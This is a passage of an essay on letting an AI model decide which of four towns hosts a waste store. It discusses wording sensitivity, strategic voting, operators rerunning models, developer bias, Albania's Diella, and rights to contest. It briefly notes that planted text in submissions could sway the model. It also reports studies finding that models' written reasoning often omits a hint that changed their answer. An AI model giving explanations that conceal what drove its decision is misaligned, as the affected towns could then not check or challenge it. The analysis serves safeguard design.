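Suppose the choice has come down to towns A and B. The councils write 100 versions of the request, each presenting the same facts in different words and order, and run each version once. The AI gives the store to A 70 times and to B 30 times.

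If the councils had run only one version, picked more or less by accident, A would have had a 70% chance of getting the store. That would have been a lottery with undeclared odds, and it would have lacked the sanitizing effect that Stone values in lotteries.

The obvious improvement is to run five versions and go with the majority. If the runs are independent, A gets the store when it comes up three, four or five times:

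10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

If each run picks A 70% of the time, the majority of five runs picks A about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so about 98% of the time. Adding runs makes the procedure much more consistent, but these percentages measure how often it picks A, not how likely A is to be the right choice. If the store belongs in B, adding runs makes the wrong choice more likely, from 70% with one run to about 84% with five and 98% with 25.

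Training can also improve consistency without improving judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

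The figure of 84% also assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that a clerk uses the same order of submissions for all five runs, and that half the time this order alone decides all five results. In those cases the five runs amount to one, so the majority would pick A only about 77% of the time overall (half of 70% plus half of 84%).

Repeating one wording five times can be even less informative. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that answers at random whatever the wording from one whose answer depends entirely on the wording. Either could produce the towns' 70 to 30 split. With the second kind, five identical requests would all return the same verdict, and the councils would think they had a clear answer. Lowering the temperature can turn the first kind into the second. When Feng and colleagues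 set it to zero for a Qwen model, repeated runs agreed far more often, but the verdict depended almost five times as much on the wording.

Using several companies' models would only partly solve this, because they can lean the same way, as two of Du's did. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of the answers, but each model agreed with the court on only 46% to 54%. Similar training may have given the models similar leanings, or the summaries may have favoured one side. In either case, a unanimous decision by models would be weaker evidence than one by strangers.

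### What the towns can do, and what it costs

The first precaution is to name a fixed version of the model in the agreement, so that an update can't change the decider partway through. This reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four fixed models at temperature zero on a cloud service. On one benchmark, the steadiest changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and the least steady up to about 10%. An older version that Ayyagari had planned to test disappeared from the service during the study. The towns' model could also disappear between the vote and the verdict, or before a losing town could repeat the test. The towns could avoid this by choosing a model whose developer lets them store a copy, even if a better one was available only as an online service.

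Engineers can also make a model give exactly the same output every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that its software does this but runs about 34% slower. That slowdown is serious for a company with millions of users but trivial for four towns with a single question. Identical outputs would let anyone check that the published verdict came from the published request. The verdict would be no less accidental, though, because the model would still consistently give the store to A under one wording and to B under another.

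The councils should therefore publish the full instructions to the model before they write their submissions. These should include the order of the documents and the point at which the model gives its verdict, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that such details changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. Publication would let a council object to a slanted question before the model answers it, but it would also let everyone tailor their submissions to the instructions.

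A standard form for submissions would reduce the advantage of good writing. Each council could answer the same questions in the third person and at the same length. But the form would give residents less of a voice, because an official filling it in may leave out what the residents most wanted to say.

Repeated runs cost little. Ayyagari recommends at least five when researchers use models as judges. Four submissions can be arranged in 24 orders, and the towns could run all of them, each with a different wording. They would have to fix the number of runs in advance so that nobody could stop at a result they liked. They should also publish every run, because hiding some would present a divided verdict as a settled one. Publishing them would not help Town A accept the result, since it would read several well-argued verdicts that would have spared it.

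If the runs split, the towns can hold a real lottery. Feng and colleagues tested a similar rule, in which a fair coin decided whenever four runs divided two against two. With the Qwen model, such ties rose from 19% of cases to 39% when the temperature fell to zero. A rule for ties can therefore decide many cases, and the towns should agree on one beforehand.

They could decide, for example, that a site must win nine runs out of ten, and otherwise hold an even draw between A and B. An AI that picks A in 99 wordings out of 100 would almost always decide without a draw. An AI that picks A in 70 would reach nine out of ten only about 15% of the time. The draw would decide nearly all of the other cases, so A's overall chance of getting the store would be about 57%, compared with 84% under a majority of five.

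Weighting the draw 70 to 30 would let accidents of wording affect the odds again, even though it might seem more faithful to the AI.

An even draw discards any useful information in the AI's leaning. If past cases showed that splits of 70 to 30 usually favored the safer rock, the towns should lower the threshold for geological questions so that they follow such splits instead of drawing. They have no such record for judging which town has already done its share, so they would lose much less by settling that question with a draw.

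## Who could tilt an AI's decision, and what would stop them?

Requiring nine runs out of ten protects the towns from accidents of wording, but not from somebody who chooses the wording on purpose. A procedure is non-manipulable if no participant, operator or developer can improperly steer its outcome. The towns want a council to report a crack it finds in the rock under its site, even though this steers the outcome, but inventing a crack would be improper.

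### Residents who exaggerate

Suppose only sites A and B remain, and the AI must choose the one that residents rate higher. The residents form three blocks of equal size, and each block scores both sites from 0 to 10. These are their sincere scores:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 6 | 4 |
| Second block | 6 | 5 |
| Third block | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 18 |

B wins by 18 to 14. But the first block prefers A, so it exaggerates, reporting 10 for A and 0 for B, and A wins by 18 to 14. If the third block also exaggerates, reporting 0 for A and 10 for B, A still wins by 16 to 15. If all three blocks exaggerate, A wins by 20 to 10, and the scores show only which site each block prefers.

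A majority vote would collect that information more easily. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins by two blocks to one, and no one has a reason to lie, because voting for the site you like less can only help that site. But a majority vote doesn't measure how much people care. The third block prefers B by seven points, while the other two prefer A by two points and by one. If those points are a meaningful measure of how much people care, B was the better choice.

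An AI could try to detect the exaggeration by reading people's reasons as well as their scores, and discount a 10 that came with a weak argument. Residents would then have a motive to argue more strongly than they feel, and the AI might wrongly discount people who feel strongly but write badly.

### Three or more sites

With more than two sites, voting has the same problem. Suppose 40% of residents favor A, 35% favor B and 25% favor C, and C's supporters rank B second. A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but B wins with 60% if C's supporters vote for B instead. The university lecture notes *Mechanism Design* give an example in which a single voter can change the result this way.

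The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that, under certain conditions, only a dictatorship can remove every temptation of this kind. His theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions, such as marking a ballot, together determine the outcome, provided that chance plays no part, at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences. A person has a dominant strategy if one action serves their goals at least as well as any other, whatever everybody else does. If a procedure covered by the theorem always gives everyone a dominant strategy, one person must be a dictator, able to bring about any of the possible outcomes regardless of what the others do.

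The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the corresponding result for voting rules in 1975. If people rank three or more options, and the rule involves no chance and no dictator, somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Textbooks usually call this the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard's own theorem is more general because it applies whether or not people submit rankings. Vlek explains in *Allan Gibbard* that to say somebody has lied, we also need to know which action would honestly represent each set of preferences.

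Because the theorem is this general, it covers an AI that reads free text. A council's action is its whole submission, and there is no single honest version of it. The council has to decide which facts to put first, which sites to attack and whether to campaign for its favourite or settle for its second choice. If the model always gives the same answer to the same documents, each set of four submissions leads to one site, and the theorem applies however intelligent the model is. A council that likes C best, but can see that only A or B will win, may do better to spend all its pages attacking A.

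The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or how hard they are to find, and it also applies to a human arbitrator. But councils that can rehearse on a copy of the model will probably find more of them.

### Ways round the theorem

One way to prevent strategic voting is to use chance. Suppose the towns put every resident's ballot into a drum, draw one and build on the site it names. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the site, so you can't do better than name your favourite. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that drawing a ballot is the only method that rules out strategic voting, treats all voters alike and never picks a site that everybody likes less than some other one.

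It would be an odd way to site a waste store, though, because everyone would name a town other than their own. If residents spread their ballots evenly over the other three towns, a town with 40% of the population would have a 20% chance of getting the store, and a town with 10% would have a 30% chance.

A language model whose answers vary from run to run doesn't escape the theorem the way drawing a ballot at random does. Later theorems extend the result to procedures that involve chance, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes. Drawing a ballot works because nothing you write on it makes it more likely to be drawn, but a model's chance of giving a particular answer can shift with every sentence it reads, so a skilful writer can make the answer they want more likely.

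Some questions are safer from false claims than others because people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose the towns must decide how far the store should be from the nearest house. Each block has an ideal distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it. If the ideals are 1, 2 and 5 kilometres, the towns can adopt the middle one, 2. The third block gains nothing by claiming to want 10, because the middle answer is still 2. If the AI took the average instead, the false claim would raise the distance from about 2.7 to 4.3 kilometres. The choice of site doesn't fit this pattern, because the sites differ in too many ways to be placed along one line.

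Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each point is worth €100,000 to the three blocks in the earlier example, and any block whose scores change the result must pay what the change costs the other two. Without the first block, B would win by 14 points to 8. If the first block exaggerates and swings the result to A, it must pay €600,000 for a site it prefers by only €200,000. The third block's honest scores change the result from A to B, because A would win by 12 to 9 without them. It pays €300,000 for a site it prefers by €700,000.

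Economists call this a Clarke tax. It assumes people can put a price on what they want, which is harder on those who have little money. It also fails if blocks work together. Suppose the first and second blocks both report 10 for A and 0 for B. A now wins by 22 to 9 and would still win if either block were left out. Neither block has changed the result by itself, so neither pays anything.

The most useful protection for the towns is probably evidence that the councils don't control. The theorem applies only when participants' actions can bring about at least three outcomes. If an outside surveyor's boreholes rule out all but two sites, the residents can choose between them by majority vote, and nobody has a reason to vote insincerely. This works only if the councils can't influence which two sites remain, so they shouldn't each choose their own surveyor or pay for extra boreholes on a rival's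 land.

A submission might also contain text that somebody planted to sway the model rather than inform it. The councils could reduce this risk by publishing every submission, in the exact form the model will receive, before the model runs. The other three councils would then have the time and motive to look for anything suspicious. The councils should also check afterwards that each fact in the verdict comes from evidence and not just from somebody's assertion.

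### Choosing who counts and what to ask

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) is about AI systems that are supposed to follow the combined values of a society. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values so that the result suits the manipulator better. He considers misreporting only a small part of the problem. In his starkest example, somebody kills everyone who disagrees with him, and the AI then correctly finds that society shares his values.

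Baum identifies three decisions that come before anyone can add up values, and each arises in the siting dispute. Standing is the question of who counts, and an authority could improve its chances by leaving out the village downstream. Measurement is the question of how to find out what people value. Residents will probably answer differently if a survey asks about "a modern facility with forty jobs" than if it asks about a nuclear dump. Aggregation is the question of how to combine the answers. In the example of the three blocks, adding up the sincere scores selects B, but a majority vote selects A. Whoever can choose the method after seeing the scores can therefore choose the site without changing any scores.

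Baum argues that the people's own values can't settle these questions, because the answers determine what the people's combined values are. For the same reason, a group can't simply ask an AI that follows the group's values to say which manipulations are wrong. Some manipulations are harmless or good. Baum's definition includes teaching moral philosophy, for example, since that also changes what people value.

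A practical standard for the towns is whether the operator, meaning whoever sets up and runs the model (perhaps a clerk or a contractor), made each choice before knowing whom it would help. For example, the operator can legitimately choose between a sum and a vote in March, before anyone has scores, but making that choice in June, after everyone has them, would be highly suspicious.

### Running the model again

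Even with a fair question and an agreed rule, an operator can steer the result by running the model several times and publishing only one of its verdicts. Suppose the operator wants the store in B, which the model chooses in 30% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that B comes up at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.97

So the operator will almost certainly get the desired verdict, after three or four attempts on average. Even a verdict that comes up in only 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 runs, which might take an afternoon. A human arbitrator would almost certainly notice being asked for the same award 60 times.

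Even a careful reading of the published verdict wouldn't reveal the trick to the losing town. The model really produced that verdict in response to the real submissions, and its reasons might be as good as those in the verdicts the operator threw away.

Even if a model always gives identical answers to identical requests, the operator can change a heading or swap two documents, try again, and keep the answer they prefer. Three models, four wordings and two document orders already give 24 versions to choose from.

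Agreeing to go by the majority of 25 runs makes cheating harder, because the operator has to repeat whole batches. If each run has a 30% chance of choosing B, B wins a batch only about 2% of the time, and an operator who secretly runs ten batches has about a one in six chance of getting at least one majority for B. That is much lower than the 97% chance of getting B at least once in ten single runs, but still more than a losing town should have to tolerate.

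### Sealing the procedure

To remedy this, the councils should settle, before the first run, everything the operator might vary, from the model version to the rule for combining the runs. But publishing all of it in advance would let councils tailor their submissions, so they should keep secret the details that don't bear on which site is best, such as the order of the documents and the precise wordings, until the submissions are in.

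A cryptographic fingerprint lets someone keep a document secret and still prove later that nobody has altered it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The councils print the fingerprint in the local newspaper and release the file after the verdict. Anyone with a computer can then compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the printed one.

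If there are only a few files the councils could have sealed, an outsider could fingerprint all of them and look for the match. To prevent this, the councils add a long string of random characters to the file before fingerprinting it, and reveal those characters along with the rest.

The fingerprint proves that the operator used the promised instructions, but not that the operator used them only once. The towns can make sure that only one result is possible, however many times the operator runs the model. They need a stored copy of the model, a starting number that nobody can choose or predict, and software that always gives the same output from the same input and starting number, like the software LMSYS built.

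The councils can produce that number together. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 99, adds random characters and publishes the fingerprint. Once all four fingerprints are public, the councils reveal their numbers and add them up, and the last two digits of the sum become the starting number. If even one council picks at random, the other three can't steer the sum, because they committed to their numbers before seeing that council's. The last council to reveal could work out the sum first and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

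Any council can then check the published verdict by repeating the calculation on its own computer. An operator who has done trial runs will know how likely each verdict is but can't choose the result.

None of these safeguards helps if somebody slanted the instructions before the councils sealed them. An operator who knows roughly what the submissions will contain could write fifty sets of instructions, test each on a mock version of the case, and propose the set that most favors the outcome the operator wants. The councils should therefore draft the instructions jointly, or each propose a version and use all four versions.

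### What a drum of balls does better

Lotteries need similar precautions. Yoram's *Criteria for the acceptability of an allotment procedure* is about drawing people for political bodies, but most of its conditions also apply to the towns. Before starting, the organisers must publicly state how many people they will draw, who is in the pool, how a sequence of digits translates into names and how they will generate the digits. They must carry out the draw in public and exactly once, and everybody must see the result immediately.

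These conditions rule out deliberate fraud, but also procedures that may be honest and can't be shown to be. One reader of Yoram's post had been called for jury service in 1994 and asked how the court had selected him. He learned that a clerk picked names "at random" from random pages of the electoral register.

Another reader suggested multiplying a digit from a public barometer by digits from a stock market index. Yoram replied that both sources might be open to manipulation, and that controlling one of them might be enough. Multiplication is a poor choice because anyone who can make one of the numbers zero can force the product to be zero. Adding the councils' numbers and keeping the last two digits avoids this.

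A sealed AI run can meet the same conditions as a public draw, but the audience has to take more on trust. People watching balls tumble in a drum can see that nobody draws twice. When an operator presses a key instead, they see only a screen, and most of them would have to rely on a technician to tell them that the fingerprints match, so each council should probably send its own technician. A public draw can still go wrong, as the badly mixed capsules of 1969 showed, but outsiders could find that fault from the published results.

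### Leanings that come with the model

A developer could influence the decision without touching the towns' files. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) follows an AI system from the decision to build it to its behaviour in use. At each stage, somebody makes choices that affect the result. Developers decide which data to collect, how to label it and how to settle disagreements between labellers. They also choose what to reward the system for, which may mean trading accuracy against fairness or cost. A small number of people currently make many of these choices.

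Most such influence is probably unintended. A model may tend to favour the largest total benefit because of how its developer rewarded it in training, even if nobody was thinking about waste. Deliberate bias against a particular town is easier to prevent. If the towns use a model finished before the dispute began, its developer can't have had their case in mind, but could still have built in a preference for a big customer or for industry in general.

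An audit can look for such leanings. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision. Auditors can then test it against the standards theorists use for voting rules. Besides swapping the towns' names, auditors could strengthen the case for A and check that this never makes A lose.

Rare biases are hard to find this way. If a bias alters one verdict in a hundred, an audit with 100 test cases has about a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single strange verdict might be ordinary variation. A bias that appears only when a certain company is involved could escape thousands of tests that don't mention that company. Auditors who work for the councils should therefore use documents that closely resemble the real case and keep their tests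 secret from the developer. The councils also need to check the model file's fingerprint, since an audit of one version proves little about another.

A panel of models from different companies gives better protection against a dishonest developer. If three models vote, a company that controls one of them can change the result only when the other two disagree. Panels also reduce independent errors. Suppose each model picks the wrong one of two sites in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong in:

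3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of cases.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and reward them for similar kinds of answers. Suppose that in 5% of cases all three models are wrong because of something they learned from the same material, and that their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong in about 5.8% of cases, twice as often as before. Adding more models with the same background would never bring the majority's error rate below 5%. If most of their training text about waste came from the industry, a panel of thirty models would probably repeat the industry's view with great confidence.

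So a panel is useful mainly because it makes the decision harder to rig. The towns still need their own explicit rule, or a human on the panel who has to give reasons for disagreeing, to guard against leanings that all the models share.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has claimed that an AI can keep corruption out of public decisions. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI avatar called Diella would become minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. Diella would assess each bid "independently and objectively", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as quoted in Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

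Diella has not tested that promise. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. In February 2026 an Albanian IT expert told Shehu that no public evidence showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In November the government presented a new procurement system in which AI would support every stage but humans would make the decisions, as the state's Media and Information Agency reports in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said then that work on the system was about to begin, and that Diella was being prepared to oversee technical specifications, price limits and bid evaluation. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

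Someone who wants a contract can bribe the people who build an AI, operate it or decide what it reads, even though they can't bribe the AI itself. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society created Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Staff in at least three organisations could therefore affect how it behaved.

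Prosecutors now accuse senior officials at that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, and that authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. By mid-August prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and a court may yet reject the allegations. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

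If the allegations are true, however, some of the methods would have worked just as well against an AI that nobody had rigged. According to Tirana Times (2026), prosecutors say that competitors faced threats and violence and that businesses had to withdraw complaints about tenders. IntelliNews reports that they also suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If four firms want a contract and one of them uses threats to keep the other three from bidding, an AI that assesses every submission independently and objectively will receive a single bid, find nothing wrong with it and award that firm the contract.

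Diella's planned role would at least go beyond comparing bids. Someone writing a technical specification can describe one firm's product so closely that no other firm qualifies, and an AI that reads every specification might notice this. But outsiders can't judge how well it would work. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reported that the government had not published details of the software. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would be valuable if the auditors are independent of the agency that runs it.

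Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary rules can do a lot to increase competition in procurement. He said that direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of Albania's procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, according to the Media and Information Agency. Diella can't have had much to do with the drop, since it was a chatbot at the time. Other governments could make the same change without an AI.

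In the siting dispute, the equivalent of a missing bid might be a farmer who says nothing about his well because the waste company employs his son. An AI can't consider evidence that nobody has given it, and a sealed procedure would leave the omission uncorrected in the verdict. Before the run, the towns should let residents give evidence in confidence to someone who answers to neither the councils nor the company.

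## What must the losers be able to challenge?

Suppose the farmer's son finds a job elsewhere, and a week after the AI has chosen a site, the farmer tells his council about the well. Nobody rigged the procedure, but the AI lacked a fact that might have changed its choice. The town's options now depend on the procedure's contestability, which means that affected people can challenge a decision, someone has to answer the challenge, and the decision is changed if the challenge succeeds.

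### Four kinds of challenge

The objection about the well challenges the facts. The council might instead accept every fact in the verdict and challenge the reasoning, for instance because the AI misapplied the towns' rule. It might challenge the conduct of the procedure if the operator left the last ten pages of the council's submission out of the file. Or it might challenge the procedure's authority by arguing that the residents had approved a different model.

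These challenges call for different remedies. If a fact was wrong, somebody has to decide again with the right one. If the operator dropped ten pages, the towns should repeat the run with the pages included, even though the result may be the same. But if the residents never authorised the AI, repeating the run does not remedy that, however sound the verdict is.

Lotteries, assemblies and arbitrations each leave losers with some of these challenges once the decision is out:

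| Challenge to | Lottery | Citizens' assembly | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Only those that put a site in the drum | If somebody can reconvene or overrule it | Hardly ever |
| Reasoning | No, because there is none | If it published reasons and somebody can review them | Hardly ever |
| Conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arbitration is less harsh than it looks in the table, because the parties can argue about facts and reasoning for months before the award. The same is true of an assembly that hears from all four councils.

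A town that loses a random draw can reasonably accept the result, even though it can't challenge which ball came out of the drum at any stage. The draw involves no judgement about the town that might be false, such as that its river matters less than another town's school, so its council has nothing to refute. If the remaining sites are equally good, an appeal couldn't lead to a better choice either. As with Rawls's fair bets, the result could be unfair only if there were a fault in the draw or its terms. The towns can still argue before the draw about everything that requires judgement, such as which sites are safe enough to include.

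An AI gives reasons for its verdict, and those reasons can be wrong. If it says there are 400 people on the lorry route, the council can count them, and if it calls the river a manageable risk, the council will want to reply. A lottery gives no reasons to check or dispute, so the finality of lotteries is a poor argument for making an AI's verdict final too.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explained why being able to object matters even when those in power treat people well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, a condition he calls domination. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind.

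A state can't get everyone's consent to every tax and road, but Pettit thought its power could be acceptable if people could always contest it effectively. To do that, they need decisions based on reasons they can dispute, a channel for their objections, and a forum where those objections get a proper hearing. He later compared voters to authors and people who contest decisions to editors. In the siting dispute, the residents would be authors when they voted on whether to use the AI, and an appeal would let the losers edit the result.

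On this view, an AI that nobody could challenge would be a master, however accurate and benevolent it was. Even if a language model has no will of its own and so can't be anybody's master, the company that runs it and the councils that hired it do have wills, and the losing town would be at their mercy.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposed that people should have good reason to see an unwelcome decision as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. This "tough luck" test doesn't require that the losers win their appeal. An honest lottery passes it almost automatically, but an AI's decision passes only if the losers can find out whether somebody rigged it.

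Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Pettit to list requirements for AI. People need an easy way to file a challenge, an impartial review by a published deadline, and remedies that fix the problem. Abiri is mainly interested in whether the public will recognise an AI's power as rightful, which is closer to acceptance than to a right to bind. But he warns that organisations can win deference with appeal processes that change very little, so he would not be satisfied with a procedure that only calmed people down.

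### A right to contest

European law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Kaminski (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making*, reads it as a ban on such decisions unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a member state's law has authorised it. Even in those cases, the person must have safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

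This probably wouldn't help the losing town, because Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data is processed, and a verdict about rock and lorry routes isn't about any individual. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of group right to contest AI systems, which would suit a town much better. The EU is also revising the regulation. According to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the member states agreed on their position in October 2026.

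In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. American proposals had relied mainly on audits and impact assessments, which look at a whole system. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right as well as these checks. An audit can show that a system is right 98% of the time without helping the people whose cases it gets wrong.

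*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a scheme that sorts rights to contest decisions along two axes. The first runs from contestation rules, which set details such as the deadlines for complaining and replying in advance, to contestation standards, which state only that people may contest and leave the details to somebody else. The second runs from rights that provide only a process to rights that also fix the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a standard that provides only a process. The Fair Credit Billing Act, another case study, is a rule that also fixes the grounds. It defines the billing errors that American credit card holders can dispute and gives them 60 days to write in.

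The towns should copy the credit card law by listing the grounds for a challenge in their agreement. If the agreement granted only "a right to contest", each council would decide what that meant after learning whether it had lost. A fixed list may omit the mistake that actually happens, so the towns could add a last item for errors as serious as those listed.

### Does the second look have to be human?

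Article 22 of the GDPR assumes that a human should be available to step in. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looked for a justification of that right and found none that worked in general.

Huq considered accuracy first. On tasks that both humans and machines can do, machines often make fewer mistakes. Under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over the choice had a far lower hit rate. He then considered people's interest in taking part. Defendants in criminal trials normally take part through a lawyer, which suggests to Huq that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He took seriously the worry that AI gives more power to states and large companies, but doubted that scattered individuals could resist this by each demanding a human. Rather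 than a right to a human decision, he would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning, at a minimum, one that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's normal standards of performance.

Huq's point about scattered individuals is weaker in the siting dispute, because the losing town has a council, a budget and a lawyer. More important, he limits his argument to decisions that a state makes in large numbers and has good records for. He thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component and would remain so for the foreseeable future. He was writing before language models could discuss fairness fluently, but there is still no record to check their judgements of fairness against. His argument therefore gives some support to letting an AI make findings on safe rock that no human can override, but none to letting an AI decide which town has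 done its share.

Even supporters of strong protections no longer trust having a human in the loop. Kaminski calls this approach the least sophisticated way to govern automated decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should foster human agency by other means. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of a human review afterwards.

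Still, one of Huq's own examples shows what a good review can do. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed someone to recheck the evidence and have the power to act on it. A human official who approved whatever the program produced would not have helped her.

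### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The losing town has to know the AI's reasoning to challenge it, but a language model's explanation may leave out whatever determined its answer.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were typically longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an AI's explanation for a decision is no sign that it is honest.

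Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was bigger or earlier than another, and then asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers like these in 13% of the pairs, but the best models did so in well under 1%. Better models may seldom contradict themselves this openly, but their explanations may still omit some of what influenced their answers.

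Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. Moving the instructions often changed who got the blame, so an explanation that covered only the quarrel would have left out something that helped to decide the verdict. An explanation that a model writes after its verdict also can't have led to that verdict. Reading the explanation more carefully doesn't solve the problem either, since the answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study were sound but contradicted each other.

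A good reply is that we have never known judges' real reasons either. A judge may rule against a landlord because he reminds her of someone she dislikes. The court of appeal asks whether the evidence and the law support the ruling, not what went on in her mind. Dignum, Michael and colleagues take this approach to AI in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*. They argue that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation, because somebody has to assess the decision against a standard from outside the system.

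If the towns' rule is to choose the safe site with the fewest residents within five kilometres, and a recount shows that another safe site has fewer, the challenge succeeds however the model reached its choice. A challenge can also succeed without disputing the calculation. Bellovin's *Contestability* describes an Arkansas case in which a court faulted the state's method of assessing people for home care because the state had not given proper notice of it.

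This reply works best when the rule is exact. If the AI's task is to take "past burdens" into account, it could defend almost any choice among the safe sites, and a respectable argument could conceal a prejudice against poor towns. In that case, the losing town needs evidence of how the model behaves. It should have the right to repeat the auditors' swap tests on the stored model, for instance by changing only the average house price. If that moves the store to another town in run after run, the council has learned something it could not have learned from an explanation. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency is meaningful when it connects to something people can do. A swap test would meet that standard better than a diagram of a neural network.

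### Trust, control and efficiency

People seem to care whether they could object. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report an experiment in which 1,201 people in the United Kingdom each read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail.

Each description came in one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, officials did the work as they do now. In another, an AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but each added a paragraph about a different risk: that outsiders can't see how the AI decides (weak assessability), that the state would lose the staff and skills to manage without it (dependency), or that its decisions are hard to challenge (weak contestability). Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that they or the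 country were losing control over important decisions.

When people read only about the benefits of using AI, their trust was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But their sense of losing control was also higher, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

The risk paragraphs had much larger effects. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with officials to 5.36 when the text stressed weak contestability, and to 5.43 for each of the other two risks, increases of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust fell below its level with officials in all three cases, even though participants had also read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the state to use less AI.

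Wuttke and colleagues call it "failure by success" when governments adopt AI because it works and then lose public support as people discover its drawbacks. That may well happen, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. No participants read about the failings of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge, so some of the drop may be a reaction to bad news about government of any kind. More importantly for the towns, no version described an AI with a good appeal procedure, so the results show that people dislike hearing that they can't object, but not how much trust an appeal would win back.

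### The losing town's appeal

A workable appeal has to let in the farmer's well and keep out a rerun of the whole dispute. The towns could allow four grounds, one for each kind of challenge:

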